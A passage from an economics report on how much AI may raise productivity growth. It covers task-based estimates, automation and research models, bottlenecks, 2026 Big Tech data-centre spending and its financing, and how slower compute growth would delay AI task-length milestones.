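On a log scale, the top row accounts for half of the gap between the central estimates. Aghion and Bunel's number in that row is also their weakest, because it comes from a study that compared AI with the abilities people use at work and did not estimate a share of GDP. A nurse uses many abilities that AI also has, but that doesn't mean AI can do most of a nurse's work.

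Aghion and Bunel make a stronger argument about costs. The 23 per cent comes from research on computer vision, and using it for a decade implies that AI will not get cheaper. The same research projected that after ten years AI would be cost-effective in about 50 per cent of cases if its cost fell by 22 per cent a year, and in about 80 per cent if its cost halved every year.

### The inputs after two more years of progress

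Prices have since fallen at least as fast as Aghion and Bunel assumed. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, estimates that the price of text from leading models fell by about 24 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, even without allowing for the models' improvement. The margin of error is wide, but 50 per cent now looks like a better guess than 23. Using 50 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises his result to 0.15 points a year.

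His other inputs also look dated as measures of what AI can do. The 19.9 per cent is based on the language models of 2023, and the 27 per cent comes from experiments with early tools for writing and customer service. AI agents now complete long programming jobs with little help. But the formula assumes that firms make every profitable saving within the decade. Most firms still used AI only lightly at the end of 2025, so some of the upward corrections may apply only later.

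Other estimates built up from individual tasks mostly fall between Acemoglu's figure and 2 percentage points a year. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, which allows for likely adoption rates, puts the gain in TFP at 0.25 to 0.6 points a year and the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 0.9. The labour productivity figures are higher because better technology also leads firms to invest. Calculations based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, described in *AI Economics* (2026), give 0.7 to 1.8 points.

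Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors based their forecast instead on trends in investment in software, research and other intangible capital. MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, summarises their central estimate of AI's effect on growth as up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI did all human work for free, costs would fall by labour's share, and TFP would rise 57 per cent over ten years, or 4.6 per cent a year. Growth would then return to its old rate. The formula is also an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it is unreliable for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

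### Temporary and lasting gains

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were adopting it, and growth slowed again once everyone had one. An invention has a longer effect if it leads to a stream of further inventions, as the electric dynamo did, or if it improves research itself, as the microscope did. Acemoglu's calculation treats AI like the light bulb, as an invention that raises growth only while it is being adopted. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claimed to assess AI's effect on the whole economy while leaving out the channels that matter most.

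Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their calculation, so they call the result a possible lower bound. They check it against earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, though both accelerations later faded. This comparison attributes the whole change in growth to one technology, but it includes the new products and reorganisation that a list of existing tasks misses.

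### When capital can replace labour

In Solow's model, capital accumulation cannot sustain growth because each extra machine has fewer workers to run it. This changes if machines can do all the work. Output is then proportional to the capital stock:

Y = A · K

Here A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If the population saves a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out, the capital stock and output both grow at the rate

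g = sA − δ

Suppose people save 30 per cent of output, output is always one third of the capital stock, and depreciation is 5 per cent. Output then grows at 0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5 per cent a year, for ever. After 50 years it is more than 11 times as large. In a Solow economy with the same starting point, a constant workforce and a capital share of 0.35, output would rise by 45 per cent and then stop growing.

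Capital earns all the income in the automated economy, so growth accounting gives it a weight of one. Capital and output both grow 5 per cent, so TFP growth is zero. An economist who applied Krugman's reasoning about the Soviet Union to these accounts would wrongly predict a slowdown. Low TFP growth signals stagnation only where capital cannot produce output without workers.

Even with full automation, growth can be slow. If the same economy saved 20 per cent of its output instead of 30, it would grow only 1.7 per cent a year. Short-lived equipment also slows growth. If all equipment wore out at 35 per cent a year, as AI chips might, an economy saving 30 per cent would shrink unless its machines produced more than 1.17 times their value every year.

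When the machines also improve, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If A rises 2 per cent a year in the original example, it doubles in 35 years and growth reaches 15 per cent. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) find this result in almost every standard model where capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour. They also point out that automation can happen without robots getting cheaper. If wages keep rising, a robot that can do every job but costs too much today will eventually cost less than human labour.

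A common objection is that people cannot accumulate natural resources such as land. Trammell and Korinek reply that resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. If the resource share stayed at 5 per cent and technology did not improve, the economy in the example would eventually stop growing, as in Solow's model, but only after its capital stock had grown about a millionfold. Growth would stop much sooner if other inputs could not easily replace resources. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that the resource share may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently.

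### Automating research too

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), asked what would happen if machines also took over research. In Jones's earlier model, steady growth requires ever more researchers, and machines could multiply much faster than people. In a simplified version of the model with a constant population,

output = A · K^α

growth rate of A = constant × K^ξ × A^(−β)

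A is technology again, α is capital's share of income, ξ measures how much research depends on capital, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A one per cent improvement in technology eventually raises output and the capital stock by 1/(1 − α) per cent. The extra capital speeds up research by ξ/(1 − α) per cent, while the greater difficulty of new ideas slows it by β per cent. Growth therefore accelerates if

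ξ/(1 − α) > β

If machines do all the research and doubling their number doubles the rate of progress, ξ is one. With capital's share at one third, the left side of the condition is then 1.5. That is easily enough for computer chips, where β is about 0.2. For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek take a figure from Bloom and colleagues that implies a β of about 3, so the condition fails and growth does not accelerate. But if machines also took over enough ordinary production to raise capital's share above two thirds, the left side would exceed 3 and growth could become explosive.

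In the explosive case, the equations make output infinite on a particular date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the result is best read as rapidly accelerating growth until something outside the model stops it.

Even without permanent acceleration, automated research could bring a long period of fast growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips has been doubling every ten months.

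Research already relies more on capital in some fields. In *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson estimated how progress in computer vision depended on researchers and on computing capital, and found that it needed much more capital than traditional research. Trammell and Korinek cite the paper as evidence that capital's share of AI research has been growing at an increasing rate. Suppose that, in the model above, β is 3, capital's share is one third and the population is growing. If ξ rose from 0.2, Douglas and Verstyuk's figure for research services, to 0.5, and researchers mattered correspondingly less, long-run growth would be about a fifth faster, a useful gain but far from explosive growth.

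There are also reasons automated research might disappoint. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a thousand times as many virtual researchers may not speed up progress much. Useful discoveries may require information that comes only from making and using things. And a company that expects a rival to overtake its invention within weeks has little reason to pay to develop it.

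### Tasks that resist automation

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to bottlenecks, which most economists take more seriously than AI developers do. The fullest version of the argument is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft whose numbers may still change. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. Writing σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, making some tasks free and unlimited multiplies output by

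(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is those tasks' share of GDP. The formula applies when σ is below one, which means that more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth, but it would rise by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5, more than triple at 0.75, and grow without limit as σ approached one.

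The example also leaves the displaced workers idle and the capital stock unchanged. If capital, cognitive work and other human work each earn a third of income, the same model gives much larger gains once the displaced workers find other work and the capital stock adjusts.

| What happens after AI takes over cognitive work, with σ = 0.3 | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Displaced workers stay idle and capital does not change | 19% |
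| Displaced workers move into the remaining human work | 48% |
| Capital also grows in proportion to output | 169% |

These figures assume that a displaced analyst can work as well as an experienced electrician or nurse, so the actual gains would be smaller or take longer. Still, the numbers in the bottleneck argument are small partly because everything else is held constant. The main conclusion holds, because even the largest gain is finite and happens once. Sustained growth requires machines to keep taking over more of the remaining tasks.

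A simple rule follows for an economy with plenty of capital, where people do not get better at the tasks they keep:

growth of income per person = share of remaining human tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − σ)

As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest and get more of each one done. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4 per cent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 per cent. This may be why growth stayed steady through two centuries of automation. AI can speed up growth only if it automates a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year than earlier machines did.

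Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the US had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, its businesses would have lost 87 per cent of the TFP growth that followed, even with machines improving as fast as they did. On this account, much of measured technological progress came from replacing people with improving machines. The estimate depends on a history of which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti compiled this history by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

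They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. In this faster simulation, growth starts at 4.2 per cent and exceeds 6 per cent by 2030. American output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent over the latest year, so the economy is not yet on that path.

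The strongest objection to the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks disappear if machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and growth in their model becomes explosive in that case. In the slower simulation, however, an economy that will one day automate every task looks the same for 75 years as one where people always keep 3 per cent of tasks. Past growth therefore cannot show whether the last bottlenecks are permanent, which depends on what AI and robots can eventually do.

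### Tests for an approaching acceleration

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth. If machines were beginning to substitute for people well enough to drive growth on their own, growth should be speeding up, capital should be taking a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rapidly rising share of capital. According to Trammell and Korinek, Nordhaus found that growth was not speeding up and that information technology's share of capital was not rising rapidly. Capital's share of income had risen modestly at most, for reasons that probably had little to do with computers, and capital and labour still complemented each other.

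One of the two has since extended the tests to 2025. The conclusions did not change, and there was little sign of a takeoff in the industries that supply robots and computers. The update does not cover the data-centre spending of 2026. The tests are also better at detecting gradual changes than sudden ones. If AI automates research first, growth could accelerate with almost no earlier sign in the national accounts, so a negative result is only weak evidence against that possibility.

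Bontadini and colleagues propose two measures that apply specifically to AI: the cost of using AI capital, and the income it earns compared with labour. They belong together because a fall in the cost can move the income either way:

AI capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (wage ÷ cost of AI capital)^(σ − 1)

Here σ measures how easily AI capital replaces labour. If AI's cost falls by 40 per cent relative to wages, its income relative to labour's rises 29 per cent when σ is 1.5, but falls 23 per cent when σ is 0.5, even though firms use more AI. If AI's share of income rose while its price fell, that would be a sign that AI was replacing labour on a large scale.

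The cost is certainly falling. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that it falls by 38.5 per cent a year after adjusting for the models' greater capability, although they use only 19 model releases. They adjust by dividing each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since that scale has no natural zero, the result depends on an arbitrary starting point, and the simple price per unit of text is easier to interpret.

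The income share of software and related research has risen sharply in the United States since 2017, mostly among companies that produce software and only modestly elsewhere. The official figures understate the spread of AI to other industries, because a firm that rents AI through the cloud records it as a purchased service instead of capital. Adding cloud payments back narrows the gap between software producers and other industries, though these payments also cover ordinary computing.

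Bontadini and colleagues also estimated how firms in 12 countries responded to changing input prices between 1998 and 2019. Every elasticity relevant to their forecast was below one, so in their simulation a steep fall in the price of computers and software raises labour's share of income. This supports the bottleneck argument for older technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a machine that can do a worker's whole job may replace labour far more easily than spreadsheets did.

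### What forecasters expect now

Jason Furman expects AI to help raise American productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, but not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. In a July 2026 interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), he estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. He thought perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use it well, so productivity could keep rising even if the models stopped improving. An extra percentage point of growth a year would make output per hour 22 per cent higher after 20 years than it would otherwise be.

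Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that none of the productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 had come from TFP. His claim seems too strong for 2024, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about half of that year's growth to TFP. TFP growth did slow in 2025, however.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks growth may well accelerate eventually but expects bottlenecks to delay the largest gains. He notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist (2026) draws the practical conclusion in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

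By contrast, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The blogger heard Jones present his work and found much of it sensible, but expects automation to happen earlier than Jones considers.

| Growth of income per person | Time to automate half of the remaining human tasks | Who expects roughly this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 66 years | Furman's starting point |
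| 2.5% | 40 years | Furman; Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, by 2075 |
| 10% | 10 years | Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, by 2040 |
| 30% | 3 years | Bayesian Investor, by 2040 |

*Calculated with σ at 0.3 and on the assumption that automation supplies all the growth.*

The 30 per cent forecast holds only if machines take over half of the remaining human work, including physical work, about every three years, and investment keeps pace. Progress in coding and mathematics makes this more plausible for office work than it was in 2024. That progress is much weaker evidence for work in building sites, hospitals and kindergartens, where a cheap and capable robot would be stronger evidence than another improvement in language models.

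In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. They think it will transform the economy, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, even where AI can do the work. The slow electrification of factories supports this view, as does most firms' limited use of AI today. Their argument would be weaker if new companies could run almost entirely on AI from the start, since these would have few old procedures to change and could take customers from firms that adapted slowly.

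## The 2026 spending plans and what slower investment would do to AI progress

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) predicts that their spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. AI developers rely on the computing capacity this money buys, so slower spending would eventually leave them with less than they had planned for. How much AI progress would slow depends on whether researchers would keep finding better methods without the extra compute.

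### Plans and commitments

| Company | Spending forecast for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Source: Fitzgerald.*

These totals cover more than AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and part of that $51 billion was for ordinary cloud computing.

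By late October the four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this includes $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years. If all the leases averaged 20 years, the rent would be about $65 billion a year, which is small compared with current spending. The other orders include equipment and energy, but also content deals at Alphabet and Amazon that are unrelated to data centres.

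Adding the commitments to the spending forecasts would count some purchases twice, because a chip ordered in 2026 becomes capital spending when it arrives. Leases let a company expand while someone else pays for most of the construction. Meta is funding a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Such contracts make a sudden stop in construction less likely, but they oblige companies to pay for capacity that customers may not want.

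### How long spending can keep doubling

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 put the five companies' capital spending at 1.2 per cent of American GDP in 2025 and 2.4 per cent in 2026. These shares are approximate because the companies also build abroad.

If spending doubled every year after 2026 while American GDP grew 3 per cent a year, spending would reach 9 per cent of GDP in 2028 and almost 18 per cent in 2029, about as much as all American private investment in buildings, equipment and software today. In 2032 it would exceed GDP. Measuring against world GDP, which is more than three times as large, would postpone these dates by less than two years. Spending growth is already likely to slow. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion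 in 2027, an increase of 44 per cent, but even if spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach 18 per cent of GDP in 2032.

Compute can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it over time. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Together, these multiply compute by 3.75 a year, close to the growth in the largest training runs. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 69 per cent of that increase.

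If budgets stopped growing, compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year as chips got cheaper. If companies halved their budgets once and held them there, cheaper chips would make up for the lost compute in about 20 months. But chipmakers pay for their growing research out of sales, so a long slump in orders could also slow the fall in chip prices.

### Power and construction time

Some limits on compute have little to do with budgets. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

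Long construction times also force companies to commit money before they know what demand will be. A company that doubles its compute every year and needs two years to build a data centre must now order four times its present capacity. If construction takes three years, it must order eight times its present capacity. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that lengthening lead times would slow the growth of compute.

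Electricity accounted for only 4 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so AI companies could afford to pay much more for it, but getting enough of it is harder. Wachter and Wachter assume that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $12.5 billion, and cite another estimate of up to $40 billion. At those prices, $730 billion buys between 18 and 58 gigawatts. If spending doubled twice more, companies would be adding between 73 and 234 gigawatts in a single year, while the United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average.

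### What the investment has to earn

Wachter and Wachter calculate how much productivity would have to rise to justify the spending. They start from 2022, when the five companies invested $155 billion. They assume that this just replaced the quarter of the companies' equipment that wore out each year, which implies a capital stock of $620 billion. Actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock.

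In their model, the most profitable amount of capital rises in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity rises by a factor of m before 2024, then over the four years

total investment ÷ initial capital = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m

The first term covers replacing worn-out equipment in the first year, the second covers expanding the stock to its new size, and the third covers replacement in the other three years. Setting the left side to 3.95 gives m ≈ 2.7. The productivity of the AI sector, which includes the five companies' other business, would therefore have to nearly triple. If it does not, the companies risk bankruptcy, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026).

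The AI sector started small, so a 2.7-fold rise adds only about 5 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider one or two further jumps of the same size, and two would add 58 points. They assume a 50 per cent chance of a jump in each of two years, so these scenarios are more illustrations of uncertainty than forecasts.

The figure of 2.7 depends on the starting point. If half of the $155 billion had nothing to do with AI and never changed, the required rise would be about 4.4-fold. More importantly, the calculation shows what managers would have to believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, for which demand fell short. They also note that competing companies may each build for a market share that they cannot all win.

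In the model, equipment must earn 40 cents a year for each dollar invested, with 25 cents covering depreciation and 15 cents as a return. On $730 billion of new equipment, that is $292 billion a year. Carpinelli and colleagues cautiously estimated that a fully used rack of AI chips earns about a dollar a year per dollar invested. At 2026 rental prices, then, a busy data centre earns far more than the required 40 cents. Investors would lose money if the new capacity pushed prices down sharply or stood idle, or if the AI companies renting it ran out of money.

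### Borrowing

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of profits. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. They spent roughly $630 billion over the latest twelve months, so spending $1 trillion in a year would use up the remaining $62 billion and require about $300 billion more from their operations, lenders or shareholders.

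The Bank of England estimates that AI-related bond sales by large technology companies will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also expects these companies' financing needs to grow again in 2027. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank puts the total exposure of six companies, measured by their obligations rather than estimated losses, at just over $4 trillion. This is more than Bloomberg's count partly because it includes existing debt and guarantees and adds SpaceX.

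In the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker records a sale, but its future sales depend on the AI company raising more money. If one lender withdraws, several companies can lose revenue at once. The committee thought such links made trouble in one market increasingly likely to spread to others.

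### An earlier warning

Martens (2024) argued in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth* that these costs were on an unsustainable path. He estimated that advanced economies would need productivity growth of 3 per cent a year to support that path to 2030. He feared that without large productivity gains, investment would dry up in an "AI winter".

Total spending has since grown faster than he expected. He thought the world's AI hardware might cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s, but on Wachter and Wachter's figures five companies alone will have spent $1.36 trillion between 2024 and 2026, though some of it was for other purposes. Productivity growth has stayed below his 3 per cent even in the United States, where output per hour grew 2.4 per cent in the latest year. Companies kept investing anyway, first from the profits of their older businesses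 and then increasingly with borrowed money. His condition might still hold over a longer period, but it did not reliably indicate when spending would stop.

He also extrapolated the cost of training a leading model from $120 million in 2023 to about $60 billion in 2030. On that path, a leading model would have cost about $1.7 billion in 2026. Yet Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. That many operations would cost roughly $140 million if a chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rented for $2 an hour. Much more of the money went to experiments and to running models for customers than to these training runs.

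### Revenue and falling costs

Companies defend the spending by pointing to demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it over the two years. Capital spending on the same business doubled in one year, so investment is currently growing faster than the revenue it is meant to produce.

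Anthropic's revenue seems to be growing faster than its costs. Earlier estimates had its revenue growing about tenfold a year and its compute spending growing fourfold. At those rates, a company whose revenue covered a quarter of its compute costs would cover all of them in about 18 months. Few companies keep growing tenfold for long, however, and a company that raises money to buy compute must pay for it even if its revenue growth slows.

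Falling costs also help. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. Meta says its personal agent, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year. Users benefit from these savings more reliably than investors do. If the price of a task falls fivefold, customers must buy five times as much for revenue to stay the same, and competition may prevent companies from keeping much of the saving.

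USC Marshall's *Quoted* summarises another defence, that investments with poor early returns can drive long-term progress, as they did at Tesla, Amgen and Amazon. All three companies survived, so the argument would be stronger if it also counted companies that invested as heavily and failed.

### From compute to longer tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much AI progress would slow if investment did. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

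Their model has two equations:

task length = F(A · C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. F is an unspecified function of effective compute, and λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research. The second equation is Jones's model of research with experiments in place of researchers. On a steady path, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, and so

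growth of task length = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises one per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95. Suppose training and experimental compute both rise tenfold. With the same methods, the models can do tasks 2.8 times as long. The extra experiments eventually make methods about nine times as efficient, which lengthens tasks by another factor of 2.7. Altogether, tasks become nearly eight times as long, and almost half of the gain, in logarithms, comes from methods that the compute paid for.

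If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. Adding human researchers changes this only a little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, task-length growth would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues used press reports of OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030 and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its previous rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

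| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

*Source: Whitfill and colleagues.*

The delay grows with the number of doublings still needed. If task length doubles every 14 months instead of every seven, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and a milestone six doublings away arrives 42 months late. AI that can reliably complete month-long tasks is therefore delayed more than AI that can complete week-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate.

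The last row allows for the possibility that extra compute increases the length of tasks models can complete by less as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested for this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four powers of ten, but levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They did not regard the evidence as decisive because it came from only two families.

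The model's calendar dates are already doubtful. Its past trend has task length doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, while METR's more recent data showed growth of about tenfold a year. Task length may therefore reach these milestones earlier than even the past trend implied. The model's estimates of relative delays could still be useful if compute causes progress in the way the model assumes.

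### Would better methods keep coming?

The test on open models supports only the first equation. It compares models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so it does not test whether more experiments produce better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input that limits research. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an acceleration driven by AI researchers alone.

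Genewein and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and methods would cut the compute cost of a fixed workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The estimate covers only what AI can already do, and they note that more advanced models may need much more compute.

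The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. The table shows gains after five years, using γ = 0.454 and starting from a steady path on which compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold.

| What happens | Compute | Efficiency | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 1,159× | 243× | 298× |
| Budgets stay flat, methods improve as before | 7.6× | 243× | 30× |
| Budgets stay flat, methods depend on experimental compute | 7.6× | 12× | 8× |
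| Compute itself stops growing, methods depend on it | 1× | 5× | 2× |

*Flat budgets still buy 1.5 times as much compute each year. The last two rows use the second equation with λ = 1.*

Flat budgets would greatly slow progress in either case, but models would still improve. Estimates of task length after five years differ almost fourfold between the two views on methods.

It is hard to tell from past data which assumption is right, because experimental compute and efficiency grew together. Some of the best improvements of the past decade saved little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones, which supports the more pessimistic assumption. Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 supports the more optimistic one if AI assistance caused most of it, because AI could then supply research labour that the model leaves out. But Anthropic was also buying more compute, so its progress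 is weak evidence about what would happen on a flat budget. The outcome would probably fall between the middle two rows, with efficiency gains slowing, but less quickly than if experiments were the only input.

### What a fall in spending would reveal

A fall in AI spending would be better evidence about what investors expected to earn than about what the technology could do. Companies might cut spending because AI had disappointed them, but also because interest rates had risen, a lender had failed or a power connection was late. Cheaper chips could reduce spending without reducing compute. American investment in information technology slumped after 2000, for example, yet productivity growth rose.

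Existing equipment would also keep working. If a quarter of the remaining equipment wore out or became obsolete each year, 56 per cent would be left after two years without new purchases. Companies that had overbuilt might rent out that capacity cheaply, which would hurt their lenders but help anyone running AI models.

Even if AI progress slowed after a spending cut, the cause could be either that researchers lacked the compute to test good ideas or that they were running out of good ideas. Distinguishing between the two would require developers to report how much training compute their newest methods save at a fixed scale and how much experimental compute they used to find those methods. If new methods kept cutting training compute threefold a year for several years on a flat research budget, Whitfill and colleagues' second equation would be wrong. The evidence would have to come from a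 company at the frontier, with no rivals to copy.
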